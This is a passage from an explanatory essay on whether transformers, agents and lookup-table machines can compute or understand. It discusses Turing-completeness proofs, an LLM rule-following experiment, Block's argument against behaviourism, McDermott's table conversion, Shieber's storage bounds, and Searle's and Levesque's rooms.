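The comparison is a little unfair, because there is a procedure for building these families of transformers, whereas suitable circuits exist even for problems that no procedure can solve. Brösamle and Eckstein wrote a program that turns a Turing machine's rules into a transformer. But a company that releases a model doesn't build a new one each time someone types a longer question.

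Cui and colleagues think we should ask what a fixed model can do together with the software that decides what goes into its context window. Some software, including coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, can summarize the earlier text when the window is full. If the summary has a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible summaries, so the system is a finite automaton again. The summaries in Brösamle and Eckstein's proof avoid this because they can be as long as the computation requires.

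If software treats the text as a queue and adds one token for each one it removes, the system has as much memory as the input took up. Adding a store that the model can read from and write to without limit makes the system universal. Letting the model run Python programs does too, but Cui and colleagues say the system would then be universal whatever model it contained.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (September 2026), Qiao, Yu and colleagues proved that a single transformer with fixed precision isn't Turing complete, even if its context window and the number of notes it can write are unlimited. In the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on, each extra "+1" changes the right answer. But as the text gets longer, rounding makes the numbers that mark positions repeat, and the weight on a single token can become so small that it rounds to zero. The transformer therefore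 can't give a different answer for every sum.

Unlimited precision doesn't remove the problem entirely. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one earlier token in a text of *n* tokens changes the transformer's final numbers by at most *C*(ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n*, where *L* is the number of layers and *C* depends on the transformer. With two layers, this limit is 500 times smaller for a million tokens than for a thousand. Changing one digit can change a sum of any length, so in a long enough text no fixed transformer can always keep the right answer ahead of the wrong ones by a fixed margin.

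This does not contradict the earlier proofs, because the assumptions differ. Li and Wang adjust the numbers that mark positions whenever the window grows. Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so one token can keep its influence in a long text.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that agents can be universal, meaning that for every Turing machine there is an agent that gives the same results. Each agent uses finite-precision transformers to choose and carry out its actions, along with a memory and some simple tools. Each transformer needs to handle only a small piece of the work at a time, so its limited precision no longer matters.

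### Four models and 116 machines

The theorems assume that a model never makes a mistake. Lima and colleagues tested how well real models follow a Turing machine's rules. They generated 116 random machines with two, four or eight states, each of which stops after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 moves. They gave the machines to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

The prompt divided each move into seven small steps, which the model had to explain as it went. A program checked the new tape after every move and ended the run at the first mistake. Each model ran each machine twice, for a total of 928 runs. One run kept the full conversation in the context window, and the other kept only the instructions, the rules and the current tape.

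Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 moves. Gemini did best, but its accuracy was below 25 per cent from 60 moves onwards. Only Gemini and GPT-5.2 completed any of the 128-move runs, and only when they had the full conversation.

Lima and colleagues describe the 25 per cent as the chance of getting a move right, which makes the models sound much worse than they were. The figure is the share of runs still free of mistakes at move 60, among the machines that run that long. A model that got each move right 97.7 per cent of the time would have about a 25 per cent chance of reaching move 60 without an error. That accuracy is good for a single move but far too low for a computation of a million moves, unless something catches the mistakes.

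The models did better when given the full conversation, even though the rules and the current tape determine the next move. Lima and colleagues suspect that the earlier moves served as worked examples.

The experiment has several limits. It included at most two machines of each kind, used the models' default settings, and gave the models no examples. The models date from June 2025 to April 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. The models also weren't allowed to write and run a program, which would be the sensible way to do this task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that could write a correct program but made mistakes when following it themselves. They add that people who can explain long division may still get 12,345 divided by 42 wrong.

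We don't conclude from such mistakes that people lack the rule for division, so we shouldn't conclude that models lack it either. But as with people, only evidence about a model's inner workings could show that it has the rule.

### Shortcuts

A model that answers without notes has to do all its work in a fixed number of layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows how it can still match a finite automaton that takes many more steps. For example, an automaton that checks for an even number of 1s reads the eight digits of 10110100 one at a time. A shortcut splits them into the pairs 10, 11, 01 and 00, which contain an odd, even, odd and even number of 1s. Combining neighbouring pairs gives odd and odd, and combining those gives even. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and 1,024 digits would take ten rounds. For some automata, the number of layers doesn't have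 to grow with the length of the input. In experiments, models learned such shortcuts through ordinary training.

In *What Do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) builds on this by arguing that people process language with structures richer than a list, such as trees, while a transformer's internal format is at best a list. He concludes that language models are models of the texts they learned from, not of the human abilities that produced those texts. In his view, language is partly a technology for turning bits of text into new text, which people and models have learned to use in different ways, so he doesn't mean his conclusion as an insult. Klein considers only simple models like the first GPT, and he published the paper as an archived draft that he wasn't entirely happy with.

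He may be right that models and people use different procedures, just as looking up sums in a table and carrying digits are different ways to get the same answers. But a list is less of a limitation than he suggests, at least for a model that can write notes. A Turing machine's tape is only a list of symbols, and the machine can keep track of clauses nested to any depth by rewriting it. To know whether trained models have built something like a tree out of simpler parts, we need evidence about what they represent internally.

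### The notebook and its owner

Schuurmans's model and its external store are computationally universal only together. Similarly, if human memory is finite, a person such as Turing's clerk is a finite automaton without paper to write on.

We still credit the sum to the clerk alone, partly because the clerk decides what to write down and when to look at it again. With language models, the outside software often makes some of those decisions. When software prompts a model to criticize its own answer and try again, van Duijn and colleagues think it is debatable whether the model or the software is doing the reflecting. So it can be unclear how much credit the model deserves, and Turing completeness doesn't settle that question.

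Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch likely phrases together without reasoning. In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) reply that a transformer is mathematically a programmable computer, not just a pattern matcher. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting the next token rules out general computation, but it does little to show that models understand what they write, because general computation is so easy to achieve.

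Given enough paper and patience, the Lisbon porter could already carry out any program that someone wrote down for him in Portuguese. But this ability doesn't enable him to answer a thirty-first question in Finnish, because nobody has given him a program for that.

Notes matter if behavioural sufficiency is true. A system with a fixed window and no notes will eventually be unable to say what your first question was, so it cannot respond sensibly to every question in a conversation of any length. A growing store of notes removes that obstacle.

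But a longer tape doesn't give the symbols on it a meaning. The machine that matches As with Bs would run the same way whether they stood for orders and payments or for opening and closing brackets. With more tape it could check longer strings, but nothing in its rules would make an A stand for an order. An agent's tools might connect its symbols to things, if one of them read a thermometer or sent up a breakfast tray. Such a connection doesn't require universality, though. A lift's controller is a finite automaton whose signals have causal links to real floors, while a universal machine in a sealed room may have no such links to anything outside.

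## Whether a system that only looks up its replies understands them

According to behavioural sufficiency, a system understands if it can respond sensibly to whatever people say, regardless of how it produces its words or whether they have causal links to anything. Block wanted to refute the strongest version of this view, so he first repaired the weaker ones.

He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. His argument bears on understanding because something without thoughts can't understand what anyone says to it.

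### From passing a test to having a capacity

The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. That makes the test infallible, so it would be absurd to ask whether a machine had passed by luck. A better version says that an intelligent system is *disposed* to pass, which allows for lucky passes and unlucky failures. But it still depends on the judges, who might fail an intelligent machine because its odd style gives it away, or pass an unintelligent one. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, mostly picked out words like "father" and turned people's remarks into questions. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

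Block therefore drops the judges and, for the sake of argument, lets behaviourists assume that they can define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's opinion about what is intelligent. Intelligence then becomes a disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those nobody happens to make.

Philosophers already had three objections to defining mental states by dispositions:

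1. What people do depends on their other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer only if they believe it's ice cream and not a joke involving axle grease. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made this point in the 1950s.
2. People can act. Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and one can equally imagine people who show every sign of pain and feel none.
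3. Paralysed people can be in pain without any disposition to wince or cry out.

An intelligent being might likewise be paralysed, or might think it wise to play dumb. Block handles these cases by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". A disposition concerns what a system does when it receives a certain input, while a capacity concerns what it does if it is also in a suitable internal state, such as wanting to answer and not being paralysed by a poison. Someone who plays dumb can still talk sensibly, so they have the capacity.

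Not just any internal state can count, or everyone would have far too many capacities. Block points out that surgeons could have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but that possibility doesn't give him the capacity to bear children. Similarly, the Lisbon porter could learn Finnish, but he doesn't yet have the capacity to speak it.

Block's "neo-Turing Test conception" holds that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. The older objections don't apply to it. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it's hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

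### The argument from the machine

Block's counterexample is his machine that finds every reply in a stored list. His argument runs:

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is true, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine isn't intelligent.
4. Therefore the neo-Turing Test conception is false.

To support the second premise, Block compares the machine with a two-way radio. If you talk to a clever friend by radio, sensible replies come out of it, but the radio has no capacity to produce them, because your friend has to hear each question. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never hear the questions, so the capacity belongs to the machine.

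To support the third premise, Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun in advance, for exactly that point in that conversation. But if engineers gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, Block thinks the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it.

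A person could have the same capacities as the machine and be intelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

### Copied chess and clever Martians

One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He replies with a story about Jones, who plays two grandmasters at chess at the same time, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in the other game, waits for the second grandmaster's answer, copies that back, and so on. He can't lose both games, and he learned the trick from a comic book. When we find out, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius, without changing the meaning of "genius".

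The story shows that a performance can mislead us, but Jones has no capacity to play brilliant chess. He would be lost if one grandmaster went home, so he is more like the radio than the machine. Block mentions a case closer to the machine, a person with an extraordinary memory who has learned a complete set of replies in Chinese but understands only English. That person is like the porter if he had memorized a complete Finnish card. He has the capacity, but it's hard to believe that he understands what he is saying.

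Block also has to avoid chauvinism, the mistake of calling other beings unintelligent merely because they work differently from us. Suppose we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that they reason quite differently from us. One species might apply rules of inference directly to English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Psychologism doesn't require us to deny it, because it rules out only some ways of producing behaviour and allows that many others may be good enough for intelligence.

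An opponent might answer that the machine has "shmintelligence" instead, and ask why our intelligence should be better. Block replies that he objects to the machine because its processing is too simple, not because it differs from ours. He can't say exactly what "richness" it lacks, but he suspects it has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't think he has to say, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

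That is fair if the machine lacks intelligence as clearly as the paper clip does. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether it does, because the machine processes information, however inefficiently, and that together with its behaviour might be enough to credit it with some intelligence.

Block also considers what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He thinks he might then have to admit that the machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist and still be an atheist.

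### Turning a program into a table

McDermott thinks the machine seems stupid because we imagine a clerk leafing through a table. He finds this mistake in David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. They discuss the view that having a mind is like being an amplifier. Anything that turns a small signal into a suitably bigger one is an amplifier, however it does it, and perhaps anything whose internal states connect inputs with outputs in the right way likewise has a mind. They reject this view because of Block's machine, which they compare to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

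McDermott answers that we can't discover what mental states a computer has by imagining ourselves doing its job, because a computer isn't a person following instructions. A lookup table that passes for Aunt Bertha might be in a state that amounts to remembering three sums from earlier in the conversation, but it is never in one that amounts to remembering that it looked up its answers.

For his main argument, McDermott assumes that a computer program could model a person's mind well enough to have that person's beliefs and intentions, leaving aside conscious experience. People who think this is impossible already deny that any program could be intelligent, so they don't need Block's machine. McDermott then argues that software could automatically turn such a program into Block's table, using steps like those programming tools already use to speed up programs.

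A small program can show how this works. A customer in a café makes three remarks, each of which is either "Coffee" or "How many?", and the program keeps count of the coffees:

1. Set *n* to 0.
2. Read the next remark.
3. If it is "Coffee", add 1 to *n* and reply "Coming up".
4. If it is "How many?", reply with the value of *n*.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the customer has made three remarks.

We can turn this program into a table in four stages. First, we write out steps 2 to 4 three times, so the program never has to go back. Second, we split the program into two branches after each remark, one for "Coffee" and one for "How many?", and give each branch its own copy of everything that follows. Third, since we now know what the customer has said in each branch, we work out *n* in advance and write in the number wherever the program would have replied with *n*. Finally, we delete *n*, because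 nothing uses it any more.

The result is a list of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, each with a reply. The seven that end in "Coffee" all have the reply "Coming up". The other seven are:

| What the customer has said | Reply |
|---|---|
| How many? | 0 |
| Coffee. How many? | 1 |
| How many? How many? | 0 |
| Coffee. Coffee. How many? | 2 |
| Coffee. How many? How many? | 1 |
| How many? Coffee. How many? | 1 |
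| How many? How many? How many? | 0 |

McDermott does the same with an imaginary program that models Aunt Bertha. The program reads a remark, uses its store of beliefs to work out a reply, updates the store and repeats until the hour is up. One of the beliefs might be that her husband is called Herb. The conversion software makes a branch for every possible remark, works out the reply and the new beliefs in each one, and continues until every branch runs out of time. It makes any random choices in advance. The result has no store of beliefs, but "Herb" appears in an enormous number of its entries. McDermott proves that it is equivalent to Block's table.

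The program gives the same replies after every stage. McDermott asks at what point it stops being intelligent, finds no plausible answer, and concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

### What the conversion removes

Block could reject the assumption that the original program thinks. Near the end of his paper, he describes a robot that behaves exactly as you would because its computer has a description of your psychological mechanisms. If someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the computer works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot gives that answer. Block doubts that working out what you would think is the same as thinking it. He admits he hasn't fully argued for this, and he believes some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. In his view, the robot fails because the causal relations among its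 states don't mirror the causal relations among ours.

By that standard, the café program stops counting at the third stage. Until then, the machine adds 1 to *n* whenever the customer orders a coffee. Afterwards it adds nothing, because we did all the adding when we prepared the table.

The conversion also removes a common cause. In the original program, *n* is 1 both after "Coffee. How many?" and after "How many? Coffee." If the customer then asks "How many?", the program answers 1 in both cases because it has stored the same number. In the table, the same answer is stored in two separate entries. If a fault changed *n* from 1 to 5, all the program's later counts would be four too high, but a fault in one table entry would change only that answer.

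Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson similarly object that the states behind the machine's earlier replies play the wrong kind of role in causing the states behind its later ones. McDermott thinks this is only a difference of detail. Almost any complex program that runs for an hour goes through a series of states without repeating one, so a diagram of all its possible states would look like Block's tree. The diagram doesn't show how the machine gets from each state to the next. About 61,000 binary digits, or less than eight kilobytes, are enough to give every point in a tree with 10<sup>18,350</sup> paths its own number, and the machinery that turns one number into the next could be doing very elaborate reasoning.

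So a tree-shaped diagram doesn't prove that a machine is stupid, but this argument applies only to machines that still do the reasoning, which a pure lookup table doesn't.

McDermott's challenge to name the step at which the mind disappears is also weaker than it sounds, because many small changes can add up to a big one. A man can go bald even though nobody can say which lost hair made him bald. McDermott anticipates the suggestion that his conversion gradually replaces thoughts with mere dispositions to say things, and he answers that when a conversation has only finitely many possible courses, we can analyse each belief as a gigantic list of such dispositions. But a list of everything a believer would say doesn't prove that there is nothing more to having the belief.

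Another problem comes from McDermott's own rule that a fair test must exclude any table that people made by acting out all the conversations. A single actor who answered live as Aunt Bertha would obviously be cheating. It would still be cheating if a huge crowd of actors each recorded an answer to one possible next remark and a machine played back whichever recording fit. The same is true if the actors stay two or three remarks ahead, or record the whole tree of possible conversations in advance. McDermott concludes that the finished table would only be passing on the actors' thoughts.

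McDermott thinks his conversion avoids this problem because it is mindless. But to fill in a branch, the software has to run the model of Aunt Bertha on that conversation to get its reply. If running the model produces thoughts, as he assumes, the conversion produces an immense number of them. By his own reasoning about the actors, the table would then only be passing on the model's thoughts.

We also can't defend the neo-Turing Test conception by excluding the actors' table. The table has the capacity to reply sensibly, which is all the conception requires. If we exclude the table because of how people made it, we are no longer defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

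### Where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, asks where the giant lookup table ("GLUT") came from. His subject is consciousness, not understanding, but the argument is similar. A table that can discuss its inner life as a person would is an extremely unlikely object, so its existence needs an explanation.

Yudkowsky attributes any consciousness to the process that produced or found the table, not to the table itself. If someone computed the table from a complete specification of a human brain, he says, it would be like a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person at the other end. He adds that computing it would create unimaginable numbers of people, some of them in extreme pain. If someone instead generated vast numbers of tables at random and had a method for finding one that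 talked like a person, he thinks the method itself was probably conscious.

Block had already said in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence through a cosmic accident. It would then have no programmers to echo, but its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. Such an accident is extremely unlikely, as Penrose said of getting the right table by chance, but not impossible.

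Yudkowsky first responds that the unlikely choice now comes from the philosopher who made up the story, and the philosopher is conscious. That choice explains why we are discussing this table and not one full of gibberish, but nobody within the story wrote the replies. He then says that a table that really did arise by chance wouldn't be conscious, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs". He therefore agrees with Block about the accidental table.

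The accidental table causes more trouble for McDermott because it could match, entry for entry, the table his software made from the model of Aunt Bertha. If the software's table has beliefs, then either the accidental table has them too, or having beliefs depends on a machine's past as well as on how it works now.

McDermott leans towards the first answer. He says almost all random tables would produce nonsense, but if one could pass the Turing test, we couldn't dismiss the possibility that it was a highly optimised version of a respectable model of a mind. But a random table wasn't derived from any mind or model. It can have beliefs only because someone *could* have produced it by converting a model, and that seems to be true of any table that could pass for a person. If so, the optimisation argument leads back to behavioural sufficiency, the claim Block's example was meant to test.

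The second answer contradicts behavioural sufficiency, since two machines that behaved identically would differ in what they believed. But it doesn't support psychologism, because their internal processing would also be the same. Block needs the accidental table to rule out this possibility. If we still think the machine is mindless when it has no history of copying anyone, our reason must be how it works. People who have no firm opinion about such a strange object can agree with him that behaviour isn't enough without accepting that processing makes the difference.

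### A machine that can't tell the time

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the example supports some version of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, the internal processes may be chaotic.

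Ben-Yami's earlier work suggests what kind of fault he might have in mind. Searle had imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols, without understanding any Chinese. In *A note on the Chinese room*, Ben-Yami (1993) objects that the man couldn't correctly answer "What is the time?", as any genuine speaker of Chinese must be able to. He considers several ways to give the room this ability and concludes that with any of them the room would understand Chinese.

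Block's typed machine has the same weakness. When asked the time, it can always reply "Sorry, my watch has stopped", which is sensible. It might contain the right times for one afternoon, but they would be wrong if the test took place an hour later. The machine has no capacity to tell the time, or to say what is on the desk or whether it has started to rain. It lacks referential competence, the ability to relate words to things. A behaviourist who counts this ability as part of using a language can therefore call the machine unintelligent without looking inside it.

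This is a good objection to the typed machine, but Block also describes a robot whose table covers everything it could see, hear and do. The robot could look at a clock and tell you the time. Ben-Yami's reasoning about the Chinese room suggests that the robot would understand you, while Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than the typed machine. The robot would behave the same way whether programmers filled in its table or the table arose by chance. So a behaviourist like Ben-Yami would have to accept that a robot could understand us even if all its words and movements came from a list that nobody wrote. That isn't absurd if there may be chaos inside something that understands, but many people will find it as hard to believe as the original claim about the table.

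### Definitions and evidence

A single possible exception refutes a definition, however unlikely it is, so Block's machine only has to be logically possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who thinks that passing the test logically guarantees intelligence can perhaps reply only by denying that the machine is possible or by saying that it would think. McDermott's argument makes the second reply less strange than it first seems, but it doesn't show that the table keeps the mental states of the program it came from. For anyone confident that a table produced by accident would have no thoughts, Block's example refutes the claim that the right behaviour is, by definition, enough for understanding.

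The possibility of a system that only looks up its replies is a much weaker objection to the Turing test as evidence of thinking than as a definition of it. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, point out that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. He needed to claim only that any machine that does well in his game does in fact think, not that this would be true in every imaginable world.

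A good conversation is evidence of understanding because things that don't understand seldom manage one, and imagining an exception doesn't make exceptions more common. The philosopher James Moor says that if a machine passed the test and we then discovered that a person had been controlling it by radio, we would withdraw our verdict. But the mere possibility that someone used a radio is no reason to withdraw it now.

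Sensible replies are weaker evidence of understanding when there is a real chance that someone prepared them in advance. The porter's thirty replies are weak evidence that he understands Finnish, because a guest would expect a hotel to have a card for such questions. If he also gave a sensible answer when a guest asked whether her grandmother's rye bread recipe would work in a Lisbon oven, that would be much better evidence, because hardly anyone would have thought to put that question on the card.

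## What the size of a program reveals about understanding

Block's machine looks up its replies in a table. Some computer scientists argue that nobody could build a table that covered every possible conversation, so a real machine that passes a long enough Turing test must produce its replies some other way.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) works out how long a Turing test needs to be. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test doesn't guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a judge can rule out a lookup table almost completely, with only modest assumptions about physics.

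### Sampling a capacity

In an interactive proof, one person convinces another of something by answering questions, and both can calculate a bluffer's chance of success. Shieber's example involves two large diagrams of dots joined by lines. Peter says that they have different structures, so that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria can't check this herself in any reasonable time, so she secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, scrambles it and asks Peter which one it was. He can work out the answer if the structures differ, but if they are the same, he can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of his guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

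Shieber thinks that a judge in a Turing test can establish a general capacity in a similar way. He counts a machine as having the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. Suppose a judge picks *k* series at random and the machine handles more than three quarters of them well. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do so is less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. (For 300 conversations Shieber gives 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million.)

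The formula assumes that the judge picks at random from every possible series. Most strings of characters are gibberish, though, and "Sorry, you've lost me" is a sensible reply to gibberish, so a machine with only that reply would do very well. The judge has to pick from things people might say.

Shieber adds that an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Victoria and Peter could have agreed on the answers beforehand, and a company can demonstrate a chatbot using only questions it handles well. A transcript of an impressive conversation is therefore much weaker evidence than having the conversation yourself.

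### How long a table could last

A judge who knows that a machine can handle most conversations of a certain length can ask how much storage a table would need to do the same. Shieber compares this with the storage capacity of the universe:

1. The smallest region that could store one bit is about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, because storing anything in a smaller region would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. A cubic metre could therefore hold at most 10<sup>105</sup> bits.
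2. The universe is about 15 billion years old, so the part of it that could affect a machine here has a volume of less than 10<sup>79</sup> cubic metres.
3. Together these give at most 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>.
4. English carries about one bit of information per character, since readers can guess much of what comes next. There are therefore roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> ordinary English texts of *n* characters.
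5. A table needs at least one bit for each text it covers, so the longest texts it can cover have log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>200</sup>, or about 664, characters. Shieber calls it 670.
6. That is about 140 words, which take around 40 seconds to say at 200 words per minute.

The result hardly depends on the size of the universe, because every extra character doubles the table. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, a table could cover only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of speech.

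Shieber returned to the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). A reply stored a light year away would take a year to arrive, so he counted only storage close enough for a signal to reach the judge before the test ended. This version doesn't depend on the age of the universe. He also used a stricter limit from quantum gravity, under which the maximum information in a region grows with its surface area, not its volume.

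| Storage available to the table | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Whole universe, limited by volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Only storage within reach of a signal, limited by volume | 27.1 seconds |
| Only storage within reach of a signal, limited by surface area | 18.1 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

These limits count only the time the interrogator spends talking because, as McDermott pointed out, a table with one reply to each history doesn't need extra entries for the machine's own words. If the machine talks for as long as the interrogator does, the limits double, but the 2007 figure is still only about 80 seconds.

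Typed tests can contain less than this. The median game in Jones and Bergen's trial had eight messages. If an interrogator typed four of them, with 50 characters in each, a table would need about 2<sup>200</sup>, or 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>, entries. By Shieber's estimate, the universe could easily hold that many, but the Earth has only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms.

The calculation rules out only complete lookup tables, not very small programs like ELIZA, which fooled some people with a handful of tricks. Shieber says he has answered only Block's objection and that a different argument against the Turing test might succeed.

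### Searle's room and the systems reply

Searle's argument applies to programs of any size. In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant, and claimed that the programs understood the stories. Searle replied in 1980 with a story about a room. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Searle's story and the main replies to it.

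Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more symbols, which are questions, and the book tells him which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. The argument runs:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, anything that runs it understands Chinese.
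2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program isn't enough.

The book can contain any rules a programmer likes, so the argument isn't limited to lookup tables.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, book and scratch paper does. Block, who objects only to some ways of handling symbols, was one of the first to argue for this reply.

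Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do all the steps in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, yet he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

Block and the philosopher David Cole think memorising the book would produce something like two people in one head. Cole imagines asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. The same program might also answer questions in Korean as if from someone with different memories who claims to know no Chinese. Cole concludes that if the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle, so Searle's own failure to understand doesn't rule this out. Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could create an understanding without affecting the consciousness of the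 person doing it.

Cole is right that Searle can't settle the matter by reporting that he understands nothing, but that doesn't give us a reason to think anyone else in the room understands. Some defenders of AI look for a reason by putting the computer in a robot that can see and handle hamburgers, but in doing so they concede that the sealed room doesn't understand. Another approach is to ask what the book would have to contain.

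### A room for adding numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque points out that memorising some books would teach Searle Chinese. For example, a long English–Chinese manual, with grammar and examples, would let him translate each question, think of an answer and translate it back. Searle's argument depends on a book that would let him reply equally well without teaching him the language, and Levesque doubts that such a book could exist. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, he considers a simpler task.

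In Levesque's Summation Room, a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He has a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on through twenty levels. He uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until he reaches the sum and copies it out. Levesque agrees with Searle that this man isn't adding. But the book can't exist, because it would need (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup> entries. A book with 10<sup>20</sup> of the answers, about the most that anyone could store when Levesque was writing, would be useless because the chance that it covered a random list would be 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>.

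A pamphlet would be enough. It has a table of the hundred sums of single digits and instructions for using it one column at a time. To add 47, 38 and 56, the man starts from 0 in the right-hand column and adds 7, 8 and 6 in turn, reaching 7, 15 and 21. He writes down 1 and carries 2. In the next column he starts from 2 and adds 4, 3 and 5, which gives 14, so the answer is 141. To add twenty ten-digit numbers, he has to consult the table 600 times.

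Levesque says that a man who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't realise that the marks are numerals. People can have an ability without knowing how others would describe it. If Bob speaks French and French is Alice's first language, Bob can speak Alice's first language, whether or not he knows it.

The size of the table doesn't matter much. With a table for pairs of two-digit numbers, the man could work through two columns at a time. With a device that stored the sum of any two ten-digit numbers, he could add all twenty by going down the list and tracking the carries. Levesque counts both as addition. But if the man only had to add two ten-digit numbers, and the device gave him the answer in one step, Levesque would say he couldn't add.

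Levesque's reason is that we expect someone who can add to be able to add numbers they haven't seen before. The pamphlet covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, but a small change would extend it to lists of any length, whereas a table of answers contains no method to extend. So the pamphlet's size matters mainly as a sign that it contains a general method.

Levesque thinks no other short book could give the right sums without any adding. If the man can't look up the whole answer, he has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and Levesque would call any such method addition, however odd it looked. He compares this to a method of multiplication published in 1962, which is still multiplication even though it looks nothing like what children learn. To multiply two 1,024-digit numbers, the school method needs about a million multiplications of single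 digits, and the newer method needs roughly 59,000.

### From addition to Chinese

Levesque admits that he can't analyse a book for Chinese in the same way. Instead, he challenges Searle to explain why anyone should be able to fake an unlimited conversation if nobody can fake the addition of twenty numbers, where each reply is just twelve digits long.

This counts against the picture of Searle looking up complete answers. The book would have to contain general methods for dealing with Chinese sentences, and a person who memorised it would learn those methods. By Levesque's reasoning about Bob, that person might even know Chinese without realising it.

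But Searle can accept that the book contains general methods and still deny that following them amounts to understanding. That response is hard to give for addition, because to add is to get from numerals to the numeral for their sum by a general method, and the man with the pamphlet does that. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding Chinese also consists in getting from symbols to the right symbols.

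The man's ability to add is also limited. Suppose the pamphlet uses unfamiliar marks in place of our digits, and someone shows him one basket with 47 eggs and another with 38. He can add using the marks, but he can't use the result to answer a question about the eggs, because the pamphlet doesn't show which marks go with which baskets. Similarly, someone who had memorised the Chinese book could discuss hamburgers at length without being able to point to one.

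Levesque's argument therefore supports crediting the memoriser with a good deal of inferential competence, since he would have general ways of relating Chinese words to one another. But it gives no reason to credit him with referential competence, which Searle's hamburger example is meant to show he lacks.

### Tables that grow and programs that don't

The café program from McDermott's argument shows how quickly a table outgrows a program. The table needs 14 entries for three remarks, 2,097,150 for twenty, and about 2.2 trillion for forty. To handle the longer conversations, the program needs only a different number in its last line.

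Computer scientists call growth like the table's *exponential*. They usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Aaronson describes how critics have used this distinction against Searle. They say that the room misleads us because we imagine a simple book, like a giant table. If a compact, efficient program passed the test, they argue, we would need to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason in order to explain how it passed.

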